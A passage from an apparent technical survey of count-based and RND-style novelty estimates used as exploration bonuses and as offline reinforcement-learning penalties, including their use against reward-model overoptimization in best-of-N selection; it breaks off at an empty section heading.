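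A penalty also has to cover inputs the agent has never visited. An explorer computes $\rho'$ for a frame it has just seen, so the density model should train on that frame anyway. Ostrovski and colleagues trained on each frame as it arrived, so they never had to undo an update. An offline learner would have to undo the update after every query, or each query would make an unrecorded action look more familiar.

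The size of a pseudo-count depends on how fast the density model learns. If a simple model moves each probability a fixed fraction $\alpha$ toward the latest observation, then $\rho'=(1-\alpha)\rho+\alpha$, and substituting this into the formula gives a pseudo-count total of $\hat n=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, the total is 999 however long the model trains. An input that makes up 1% of a million observations has a true count of 10,000 but a pseudo-count of about 10, so its bonus is 0.32 instead of 0.01.

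Ostrovski and colleagues faced a version of this because their network trained best with a constant step size. They multiplied the gain by $0.1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of frames so far. With this schedule, a doubling of the probability corresponds to a pseudo-count of about 144 after 100 frames and about 14,400 after a million. They chose the schedule by comparing how well the resulting agents played, and an offline learner has no comparable way to choose one.

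### What the Atari experiments found

Bellemare and colleagues first checked whether pseudo-counts behave like counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upward for 250,000, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was also wrong. They can still be used for a bonus, because they rank the two positions correctly and a coefficient can correct much of the error in scale.

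Agents then received a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$, which is at most 0.5. The best-known result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The PixelCNN version reached a higher best score than the simpler model in 52 of 57 games, but scored lower in *Montezuma's Revenge* (2,514 against 3,706).

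Some of these gains came from a change both groups had made to the learning target. They had mixed in the total reward that the agent actually collected over the rest of the episode. Ostrovski and colleagues found that this change explained most or all of the improvement in some games. In the hardest games, the agent made progress only with both the change and the bonus.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested every bonus with the same strong agent and 200 million frames. The 2016 pseudo-counts scored about 5,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, matching newer bonuses. On most of the other hard games, no bonus clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one. Pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on all but one of the easier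 games. Some of the earlier progress therefore probably came from better learning algorithms.

Game scores are also weak evidence of how accurate the counts are. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) measured accuracy directly in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 42-by-42 grid world that the agent saw only as images. The PixelCNN method gave about the same bonus to squares visited once and squares visited 25 times, although the correct bonuses are 1 and 0.2.

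### Counting cells and neighbors

Another approach groups similar inputs and counts how many fall in each group. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides states and actions into a grid and subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ from the value of unfamiliar actions, where $n$ is the count for the grid cell. If 23 numbers describe a state and action and each has ten bins, the grid has $10^{23}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

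Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that a grid can put neighboring inputs into different cells, which makes familiar inputs look new. Their method trains a network to replace each state-action pair with a short sequence of labels, then counts the sequences. They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, many of them from simulated robots.

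To save memory, Chen and colleagues store the counts in a shared set of counters. Each input adds one to several counters, and its count is the smallest of their values. Inputs that share counters can make each other's counts too high but never too low, so sharing can only cause false familiarity, which is the more dangerous error under a penalty.

Chen and colleagues also describe the penalty as falling during training while the pseudo-counts rise. A fixed dataset gains no new records, so if the counts grow because training revisits old records, or because they include actions the policy itself proposes, the penalty falls without any new evidence.

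Counting neighbors within some radius avoids a fixed grid. In the exploration experiments of *SUN* (2026), these counts gave results close to those with true counts unless the radius was too small. The right radius depends on the number of dimensions, because halving it leaves a quarter of the volume in two dimensions and about a millionth in twenty. If the radius is far too small, every recorded input has a count of one, and if it is far too large, all inputs have the same high count. Either way, an explorer can't use the counts to tell new inputs from familiar ones. For an offline learner, far too small a radius would in effect rule out every unrecorded input, while far too large a radius would remove the penalty.

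### The coin-flip network

Lobel and colleagues estimate counts without a density model. Their method uses a fact about averages: if you flip a fair coin $n$ times, score each flip +1 or −1 and average the scores, the expected square of the average is $1/n$. To see why, write the average as $z=\frac1n\sum_i c_i$. Then

$$\mathbb E[z^2]=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i\mathbb E[c_i^2]+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb E[c_ic_j]\Big)=\frac{1}{n^2}(n+0)=\frac1n.$$

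Each $c_i^2$ equals 1, and the product of two independent flips averages zero. After one flip, the squared average is always 1. After four flips, the average is 0 with probability 6/16, ±0.5 with probability 8/16 and ±1 with probability 2/16, so the expected squared average is 0.125 + 0.125 = 1/4.

The training procedure has a network compute this average:

1. Each time the agent sees a state, the program draws a fresh list of $d$ random labels, each +1 or −1, and stores it with the state.
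2. The network trains to predict the labels from the state with a squared-error loss.
3. The labels are random, so the network cannot predict them. If a state has several different lists of labels, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.
4. The program squares the $d$ outputs and averages the squares, which estimates $1/N$. The square root of that is the bonus.

Lobel and colleagues used 20 labels per visit. Their variance formula implies that, with this many labels, the estimate of $1/N$ for a state seen four times is typically off by about 0.07, when the correct value is 0.25. The network can train on any mixture of old examples, as often as needed, and doesn't have to be learning-positive. In the grid world, it estimated the bonuses accurately.

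These advantages have led researchers to use the coin-flip network with language models, where nearly every representation is unique. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies it to language-model reasoning, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to compute a bonus in RLHF.

The method can badly overestimate counts for inputs far from all the training data. The network's outputs there tend to be close to zero, and a squared output near zero means a very large count, so the least familiar inputs can get the largest counts. Lobel and colleagues correct for this by adding the output of a second, randomly initialized network that is never trained. They scale its outputs so that their average square is 1 on the states in the data. If the trained part outputs zero for a new state, the sum gives a pseudo-count of about 1.

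An exploring agent needs this correction only until it visits the state and the network starts training on it, but an offline learner needs it permanently, because it evaluates unrecorded actions at every training step and never receives labels for them. The correction also assumes that the trained part stays near zero and the fixed part keeps its usual size, and neither assumption necessarily holds far from the data. Lobel and colleagues measured accuracy on states the agent had visited, which are the ones that matter for a bonus, so their results are not evidence about the unvisited inputs that a penalty depends on.

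### The elliptical bonus

The elliptical bonus comes from linear regression. Suppose that a list of $d$ features, written as a vector $\phi$, describes each input, and that its value is $\phi^\top w$ for some unknown weights $w$. Each observation $y_i$ equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Before seeing any data, assume that the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the weights given the data is

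$$-\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2-\tfrac12\sum_i\big(y_i-\phi_i^\top w\big)^2.$$

Collecting the terms that are quadratic in $w$ gives $-\tfrac12 w^\top Mw$ with

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The weights therefore have a normal distribution with covariance $M^{-1}$, and the prediction $\phi^\top w$ has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}.$$

This is the elliptical bonus, up to a coefficient. It depends only on which inputs the data contain, not on the observed values $y_i$.

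The bonus depends only on ordinary counts when the features are one-hot, meaning each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The matrix $M$ is then diagonal, with the entry $N+\lambda$ for a pair seen $N$ times, and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, a pair with no records gets a bonus of 1 and a pair with 99 records gets 0.1.

Now take two general features and $M=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, which is the result of 99 observations of the input (1,0) with $\lambda=1$.

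| Input | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $\sqrt{1/100}$ | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | $\sqrt{1/1}$ | 1 |
| (10, 0) | $\sqrt{100/100}$ | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | $\sqrt{0.01/1}$ | 0.1 |

The input (10,0) points in the best-known direction but scores as high as (0,1), whose direction never appears in the data, so length alone can make an input look novel. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the score as a length weighted by the uncertainty in each direction. If the linear model is right, the high score is correct, because an error in the first weight has ten times the effect at (10,0) as at (1,0). But if the vector's length reflects something irrelevant, the input only appears novel. In the last row, a short vector in an unknown direction scores as low as a well-known input, so a penalty based on the score would do little to discourage it.

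This matters if the features come from a neural network. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes elliptical bonuses from a language model's hidden states and uses them to pick responses unlike those already chosen. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would remove the effect of vector length, but it would also remove the justified warning about inputs far outside the data.

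The matrix takes a lot of memory for large networks, since 4,096 features need about 17 million entries. *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids storing it by training several regressors to predict random noise and using their outputs to approximate the bonus. The coin-flip network works very similarly. If it is linear, with the recorded features as the rows of a matrix $S$ and the coin flips in a vector $c$, its weights are $(S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top c$. The flips are independent, so $\mathbb E[cc^\top]=I$ and the expected squared output is $\phi^\top(S^\top S)^{-1}\phi$. This is the square of the elliptical bonus with $\lambda=0$. Lobel and colleagues derive the expression as the linear case of their method.

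If the value is linear in fixed features, the elliptical formula is valid for every input, visited or not, which makes it more suitable for a penalty than the other estimators. The difficulty is finding suitable features. A network that learned its features from the offline data only had to distinguish the inputs in those data. It may therefore map a very different action to nearly the same vector as a recorded one, and the formula cannot detect differences that the features leave out.

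### The elliptical term as a penalty

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an offline method, PBRL, that does not need the matrix. PBRL trains ten value networks from different random starting points and uses the standard deviation of their estimates as the penalty.

If each network is like one draw from the distribution of the weights, the networks' predictions for an input have standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}$, which is the elliptical formula. In the example, the first weight has standard deviation 0.1 and the second 1, so the networks nearly agree on (1,0) and disagree widely on (0,1). Bai and colleagues prove the formula for the linear case with normal noise, but it is an approximation for deep networks.

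Ten networks give a noisy estimate of the spread. If their predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the measured spread would be less than half the true one for about one input in fifty. Such underestimates matter more for a penalty than for a bonus, because the policy searches for actions with high penalized value. Online ensemble methods have an easier task. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) explains that their loss stays under control if a constant fraction of the ensemble is optimistic at any time.

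The penalty by itself didn't work. Bai and colleagues subtracted it from the value of the next state, which did better than subtracting it from the reward, as Rezaeifar and colleagues had argued. But networks that trained only on recorded actions still produced bad values for unrecorded ones. PBRL therefore also trains on unrecorded actions, which it draws from the current policy in recorded states. No outcome exists for such an action, so the method uses an artificial target,

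$$Q(s,a)-\beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,a),$$

where $U$ is the spread of the ensemble. In their tests, performance was poor without these extra samples and much better with only two per state. Standard ways to restrain a network, such as penalizing large weights, did not replace them.

Because the target is set relative to the current value, the penalty accumulates. If the spread is 0.5 and $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ is 0.2, each update pulls the value toward a target 0.1 below its current level, and the next update pulls it down again. The total deduction depends on how long the networks disagree and how strongly the recorded actions hold the value up, unlike a fixed penalty such as $c/\sqrt n$.

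Bai and colleagues show that with one-hot features the extra samples also enter the uncertainty formula like real records, so the count becomes $N+N_{\text{ood}}$. An action with no records and 25 samples would get an uncertainty of 0.2, the same as an action with 25 real records. Their proof that the penalty stays valid requires the target for each sample to equal the correct value, which they acknowledge is impossible in practice.

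PBRL nevertheless performed well. On 15 D4RL datasets for simulated walking and running robots, its average score was 74, against about 67 for each of the two best earlier methods in the comparison, and adding fixed random networks raised it to 77. Bai and colleagues also tested PBRL's uncertainty estimates on actions outside the data. The estimates were lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher when those actions were changed slightly at random, and high after a large change or for random actions. A penalty needs this kind of test, although it checks only the order of the estimates, not their size.

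### Setting the scale against the reward

A penalty is subtracted from the estimated value, so the sizes of the penalties matter as well as their order. If an estimator overstates every count by a factor of 100, all penalties shrink to a tenth of their correct size. In the earlier choice between options A and B, this would make the offline learner switch to B.

Theory is of little practical help in choosing the coefficient. For the elliptical penalty, Bai and colleagues' theorem uses a coefficient proportional to $T\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm, for episodes of $T$ steps and $d$ features. With 1,000 steps and 256 features, that is 16,000, while the total reward is at most 1,000 if each step's reward is at most 1. A coefficient that large would rule out almost every action with moderate uncertainty.

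Bai and colleagues tuned the coefficients instead, and the best value of $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ depended on the data. Among constant settings, 1.0 did best with records from a single policy, while 0.1 or 0.01 worked reasonably well with records from a mixture of policies. They chose a schedule that falls from 5 to 0.2. Like Rezaeifar and colleagues, they compared settings by how well the trained agents performed. The coefficient for recorded data gave good results over a wider range, from 0.0001 to 0.01. Ostrovski and colleagues likewise found that their exploration bonus worked over one to two orders of magnitude, so a bonus isn't always easier to scale than a penalty.

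In RLHF, the KL penalty may determine the coefficient of the uncertainty penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an adjusted reward of $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the uncertain reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\mu=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the adjusted reward is 1. The coefficient no longer needs separate tuning, but $\sigma$ must be correct in the units of the reward. If the estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the deduction drops from 1 to 0.25, because the formula squares $\sigma$.

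## Random network distillation as a bonus and as a penalty

Random network distillation (RND) trains on random labels that never change, unlike the coin-flip network of Lobel and colleagues, whose labels change at every visit. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND as an exploration bonus that needs no counts, density model or matrix. Other researchers later used it as a penalty for simulated robots and language models, and at first disagreed about whether it worked.

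### A random target and a trained predictor

RND uses two neural networks that take the same input and output a list of numbers:

1. The program gives the target network random weights and never changes them.
2. It gives the predictor network random weights of its own.
3. Each time an input $x$ appears in the data, gradient descent adjusts the predictor so that its output $\hat f(x)$ moves closer to the target's output $f(x)$.
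4. The novelty of any input is the squared error $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$.

The target's outputs are meaningless and only give the predictor something to learn. The predictor learns to match them on inputs like those in the data.

A linear example shows why the error stays high on inputs unlike the recorded ones. Suppose each network has two weights and one output. The target's weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the predictor's weights start at 0.1 and 0.9. If every recorded input is (1,0), training moves the predictor's first weight to 0.8 but doesn't change the second, because the second feature is always zero. The novelty of (1,0) is then 0, while the novelty of (0,1) is $(0.9+0.5)^2=1.96$.

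The value of 1.96 depends on the random starting weights. If the predictor's second weight had started at −0.4, the novelty of (0,1) would be 0.01, and an input in a completely unknown direction would look familiar. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the novelty from a single output falls below 1% of its average about 8% of the time. With 32 independent outputs, the total typically differs from its average by only about 25%. As with a small ensemble, underestimates of novelty do more harm in a penalty than in a bonus.

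Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros and one other digit, varying the other digit's share while keeping the total number of images the same. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

Burda and colleagues considered the objection that sufficiently powerful training might find a predictor that copies the target network on every input, since the target is itself such a predictor, and then nothing would look new. They replied that ordinary gradient descent did not generalize this far on MNIST. In later experiments with penalties, gradient descent sometimes did generalize this far.

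RND is also related to the ensembles that Bai and colleagues used for their penalty. Suppose each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one, and is trained to output zero on every recorded input. The trained network then has to cancel the random one, which is the same task as RND's. Each output of RND's predictor therefore acts like one ensemble member, and the squared error estimates how much the members disagree. But this disagreement reflects uncertainty about a function that is always zero, so its size has no fixed relation to uncertainty about a reward.

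### What RND removes from prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- the predictor has seen too few similar examples;
- the quantity it predicts is random;
- the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer;
- training fails to find the best predictor available.

A predictor's error can be high because it has seen few similar examples, because its target is random, because it is too simple to match the target, or because training failed to find good weights. Only the first cause indicates novelty. Earlier bonuses often used the error in predicting the next observation, which led to the noisy TV problem, where an agent is rewarded for watching unpredictable noise. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem because its target is a fixed function of the input. If the predictor has the same architecture as the target,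 some setting of its weights reproduces the target exactly, so the predictor is not too simple either. Training can still fail to find those weights.

### The result in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In 2018, the best methods that learned *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's rewards, consistently found more than half, and one run found 21. Burda and colleagues' best agent, trained on both the bonus and the game's rewards, often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. This agent was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

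The scale of the bonus varies between games and over time, so "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the total bonus. It also normalizes each input, because the target network is frozen and cannot adapt to inputs that are too large or too small.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" treats a game over differently for the novelty bonus and for the game's own rewards. If a game over cut off future bonuses, an agent attempting a risky jump toward an unknown room would risk losing all of them and become too cautious, so the bonus continues across games. The game's own rewards stop counting at a game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent therefore learns a separate value estimate for each kind of reward and adds the two.

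Most of these runs used 1.97 billion frames, about ten times the 200 million in Taïga and colleagues' comparison of bonuses, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

### Can RND recognize unrecorded actions?

Rezaeifar and colleagues first considered RND for their offline penalty. They used D4RL tasks with simulated robots, whose actions are lists of continuous numbers. They trained RND on the recorded state-action pairs of a two-legged walker, then compared its error on the recorded actions with its error on random actions, actions taken from other states, and recorded actions with added noise. They found that the errors hardly differed, and suggested that RND suits images and discrete actions, where random networks are known to extract meaningful features, but does not extend easily to continuous control.

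They used a conditional variational autoencoder instead. This network compresses a state and an action into 12 numbers and then reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. The penalty is the squared reconstruction error, which was mostly higher for altered actions and grew with the amount of noise. The resulting agent scored 50.3 on average on the walking and running tasks, close to the 52.3 of the best earlier method, CQL, which trains the value network to give low values to unrecorded actions. On tasks with a simulated hand it scored 42.6 against 40.3 for CQL. (D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.)

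Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on the same dataset and got the opposite result. Their RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than its target.

A predictor that is too small cannot match the target even on recorded actions, so familiar actions get a large error too. Burda and colleagues meant to remove this cause of error by choosing a target that the predictor could represent. The explanation fits but is not certain, because Rezaeifar and colleagues did not list the RND settings behind their published figures.

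A predictor can also be too large. Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched it on unfamiliar inputs too, which made those inputs look familiar. Burda and colleagues had considered this objection. To avoid both this problem and the false novelty that too small a predictor causes, Nikulin and colleagues made the two networks the same size.

### A penalty that the policy can reduce

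Although RND could detect unfamiliar actions, it failed as a penalty. Nikulin and colleagues added it to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method in which a policy network proposes an action and a value network, the critic, rates it. The agent did worse than both CQL and a method that uses an ensemble of critics.

They suspected that the policy could not find the actions with a low penalty. With continuous actions, the program cannot compare every option, so it computes how a small change in the action would affect the value minus the penalty, and adjusts the policy to increase it. This works only if the penalty slopes down toward the recorded actions. A penalty can be low at those actions and high everywhere else, yet so uneven in between that following its slope does not lead to them.

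To test this, they removed the critic and trained the policy only to reduce the penalty, keeping SAC's usual incentive for varied actions. Recorded actions have the lowest penalty, so the policy should have learned to imitate them. On three datasets with three runs each, it did not do so when the target took the concatenated state and action as input. The penalty stayed far above its level for recorded actions, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

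Of the target designs in this test, only one let the policy succeed. It uses feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the main network takes only the action as input and computes a list of activations $h$. A separate layer takes the state $s$ and outputs a multiplier $\gamma(s)$ and an offset $\beta(s)$ for each activation:

$$h'=\gamma(s)\odot h+\beta(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount.) Suppose an action produces an activation of 2. A state with multiplier 1.5 and offset −1 turns it into 2, and a state with multiplier −0.5 and offset 1 turns it into 0. The state thus changes how the network responds to every action. Nikulin and colleagues applied this in the next-to-last layer of the target.

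Nikulin and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small problem that has four states and two-dimensional actions. The recorded actions for each state fill one corner of a square. They trained one RND with each kind of target and mapped the direction in which the penalty falls fastest from each point. With concatenation, the directions were noisy and pointed to the correct corner only from nearby, whereas with FiLM they were smooth and pointed there from everywhere in the square. They only hypothesize that the same happens in larger problems.

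They then kept the FiLM target and compared four ways for the predictor to combine state and action using six datasets of simulated hopping and walking robots.

| Predictor design | How it combines state and action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | A learned weight for every pair of state and action features | 99.9 |
| FiLM | Multipliers and offsets computed from the state | 95.0 |
| Concatenation | One joint list of inputs | 89.6 |
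| Gating | Entry-by-entry product of two transformed lists | 67.3 |

With a FiLM target, even the concatenating predictor scored 89.6, which suggests that the target's design caused most of the original failure. But each average comes from only three runs per dataset, and the six datasets also appear in the final evaluation, so the choice of the bilinear predictor may be partly overfitted to the benchmark.

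Nikulin and colleagues conclude that a penalty for continuous actions must meet at least two requirements. It must be close to zero for recorded actions and clearly higher for others, and gradient descent must be able to lead the policy to the actions where the penalty is low.

The RND bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* did not have to be minimizable or maximizable in this sense, because the agent received it as a number after each move and training never computed how it would change with the action. Research on bonuses for games therefore showed little sign of this problem. The requirement should also disappear when a program generates several complete candidates and picks the one with the best penalized score, because only the ranking matters. This prediction is based on how the algorithms work, not on an experiment.

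The finished method, SAC-RND, subtracts the penalty from the next state's value and from the policy's objective, as Rezaeifar and colleagues had proposed. It averaged 85.2 on 18 walking, running and hopping datasets, against 73.6 for CQL. An ensemble method with up to 50 critics also averaged 85.2, while SAC-RND uses two. A million training steps took about 20 minutes, compared with seven hours for the largest ensemble, which had 500 critics. On six datasets in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, SAC-RND averaged 76.6 and the best ensemble method averaged 83.6.

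These scores depend on tuning. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty coefficient separately for each dataset, with values from 0.1 to 25 on the first 18 datasets. They estimate that a user would have to try at least five trained policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results. They did not test images or discrete actions, where RND was first used.

### Many random targets

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, modified RND and tested the result as both a bonus and a penalty. They identify two faults in the original RND, which they call bonus inconsistency. Before training, some inputs get higher novelty scores than others only because of the random starting weights. After long training, the remaining errors do not follow the visit counts, so RND does not distinguish well between rare and common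 inputs.

Their method uses $N$ random target networks. Each time an input appears in training, the program picks one target at random and trains the predictor toward its output. The labels for a given input therefore vary, and the best prediction is the average of the labels so far, which approaches the mean output of all the targets as the input recurs.

Part of the new bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and this mean. Yang and colleagues show for linear networks that the difference in starting novelty between two inputs is proportional to $1+1/N$, where $N$ is the number of targets. This factor is 2 with one target and 1.1 with ten, so adding targets can at most halve the difference.

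The other part estimates the count. Let an input's target outputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. If the input has appeared $n$ times, an ideal prediction $f$ is the average of $n$ random draws from those outputs, so its expected square is $\mu^2+v/n$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{f^2-\mu^2}{v}\right]=\frac1n,$$

and the square root of the expression in brackets serves as the bonus. If the targets output only +1 and −1 with equal probability, then $\mu=0$ and $v=1$, and the expression becomes $f^2$, the estimate of the coin-flip network.

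The formula is correct on average but can give a negative result for a single output. Suppose there are two targets, which output 1 and 3 for some input, so that $\mu=2$ and $v=1$. After four visits with the labels 1, 1, 1 and 3, the prediction is 1.5 and the formula gives −1.75 instead of 0.25. In this example, the chance of a negative result after four visits is 5 in 16. A program that sets negative results to zero would remove this part of the penalty for such an input. Averaging over many outputs should make this rarer, and the coin-flip network avoids it because its mean is zero. This problem follows from the formula, and Yang and colleagues do not report it as a failure in their experiments.

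An experiment on 100 random datasets compared the bonuses from RND and the new method with the ideal ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same. Before training, when all bonuses should be equal, the divergence was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for the new method. After training, when bonuses should be proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, it was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for the new method.

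As a bonus, the new method learned faster and scored higher than RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other hard Atari games. It also did better on most tasks with a simulated hand and with a robot arm, though not clearly so on an easier one that involved turning a pen. As a penalty, it averaged 86.0 on the 18 walking, running and hopping datasets, against 82.6 for SAC-RND. On the ant mazes the averages were 76.0 and 60.9. (Yang and colleagues took the SAC-RND figures from a later paper, which is why they are lower than those Nikulin and colleagues reported.)

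This is good evidence that a more accurate novelty measure can help whether it is used as a bonus or a penalty. But as with the coin-flip network, the accuracy tests cover only inputs in the training data, not the unrecorded actions that a penalty depends on.

### How the fixed network decides what looks familiar

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied how a random network affects estimates for inputs outside the data. They built ensembles from trained networks and fixed random ones, and trained them on data in separate clusters. The same construction links RND to ensembles. With ordinary random networks, the uncertainty vanished between the clusters as well as inside them.

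They trace this to their random networks being close to linear over the whole range of inputs. If a trained network matches a straight line at both ends, it will tend to match it in the middle too, even without data there. As an alternative, they used random Fourier networks, which add up many cosine waves with random frequencies. With these networks, uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

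RND's target should have the same weakness if it is nearly linear. Suppose a driving dataset contains many examples of swerving left or right around an obstacle, but none of driving straight ahead. The penalty for driving straight, which lies between the recorded actions, might then be close to zero. The same error in a bonus would make an explorer miss the chance to try driving straight, but an offline agent might do it and crash. This is an inference, since Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested their networks only for exploration.

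Random Fourier networks also need a length scale $\ell$. The similarity between two inputs at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, which is 0.61 when $d = \ell$ and 0.01 when $d = 3\ell$. Choosing $\ell$ is therefore difficult in much the same way as choosing the radius for counting neighbors.

*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) replaces RND's random target with a constant vector. The network is trained to output that vector for all recorded state-action pairs and to output something far from it for random actions in the same states. The penalty is the squared distance between the network's output and the vector, times a scale. Training on random actions directly helps the network distinguish them from recorded ones, whereas RND relies on the predictor failing on unfamiliar pairs without being trained to. But the random actions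 are all paired with recorded states, and Srinivasan and Knottenbelt warn that such networks extrapolate poorly to states outside the data. When the agent trains in a learned simulation, the program therefore stops each simulated path once it strays too far from the dataset.

### Using RND to choose among a language model's answers

Best-of-N is a simple way to use a reward model without further training. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. As $N$ grows, the program finds more extreme scores, including mistaken ones, so selection can overoptimize the reward and lower the quality of the chosen response.

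Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract an RND-style penalty before the program chooses, and call it caution, the reverse of curiosity. The target is the first ten layers of the reward model rather than a random network, and the predictor learns to reproduce their output for a prompt and response.

The predictor trains once, on up to 5,000 responses that the language model wrote to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The program needs no correct answers or human ratings for this. When it later has to choose, it rescales the reward scores and the prediction errors so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then picks the response with the highest

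$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $P$ the predictor, $T$ the target and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The extra cost per response is about the same as running the reward model again.

Yu, Wu and Block used a language model with 3 billion parameters and a small reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that collected and rated chatbot conversations. They tested values of $N$ from 1 to 512. They evaluated the method on GSM8K and, without retraining the predictor, on 500 harder math problems (MATH-500) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at $N=512$, with the best result at any $N$ in brackets.

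| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at $N=512$ by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative gain that compares their method at its best $N$ with the reward model at $N=512$. They describe accuracy as rising with every increase in $N$, although their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

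### Reward-model features against a random target

Yu and colleagues also tried ordinary RND, with a randomly initialized target. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$.

| $\lambda$ | Target: reward model's features | Target: random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

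In this experiment, $\lambda$ divides the weight between the reward and the penalty, so a $\lambda$ of 0.8 presumably gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward. (Yu and colleagues give the setting for their main results as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The 81.1% on GSM8K fits 0.8.)

The random target helped a little at $N=512$, but its best accuracy across all $N$ was no higher than that of the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that a useful target has to capture features relevant to the task. The reward model's score depends on its internal features, so unusual features are a more direct sign that the score may be wrong than an unusual output from a random network.

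With a trained target, however, a simpler predictor may be unable to reproduce the reward model's layers even for familiar responses, which is one of the causes of error that RND was designed to remove. Predictors with a simplified architecture had reconstruction errors between 0.24 and 0.28, while predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about 0.13. Yet the simplified predictors led to better choices, with 81.3% to 82.2% correct at $N=512$, compared with 78.4% and 80.2% for the others.

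Yu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a predictor that is too good also reproduces features it has never seen, which is how Nikulin and colleagues explained the failure of oversized predictors. Another possibility is that the remaining error partly measures how complicated a response is. Yu and colleagues' reward model favored long, elaborate answers, so a penalty on complexity would improve the choice on GSM8K even if the penalty had nothing to do with missing data. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

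### What the penalty selected

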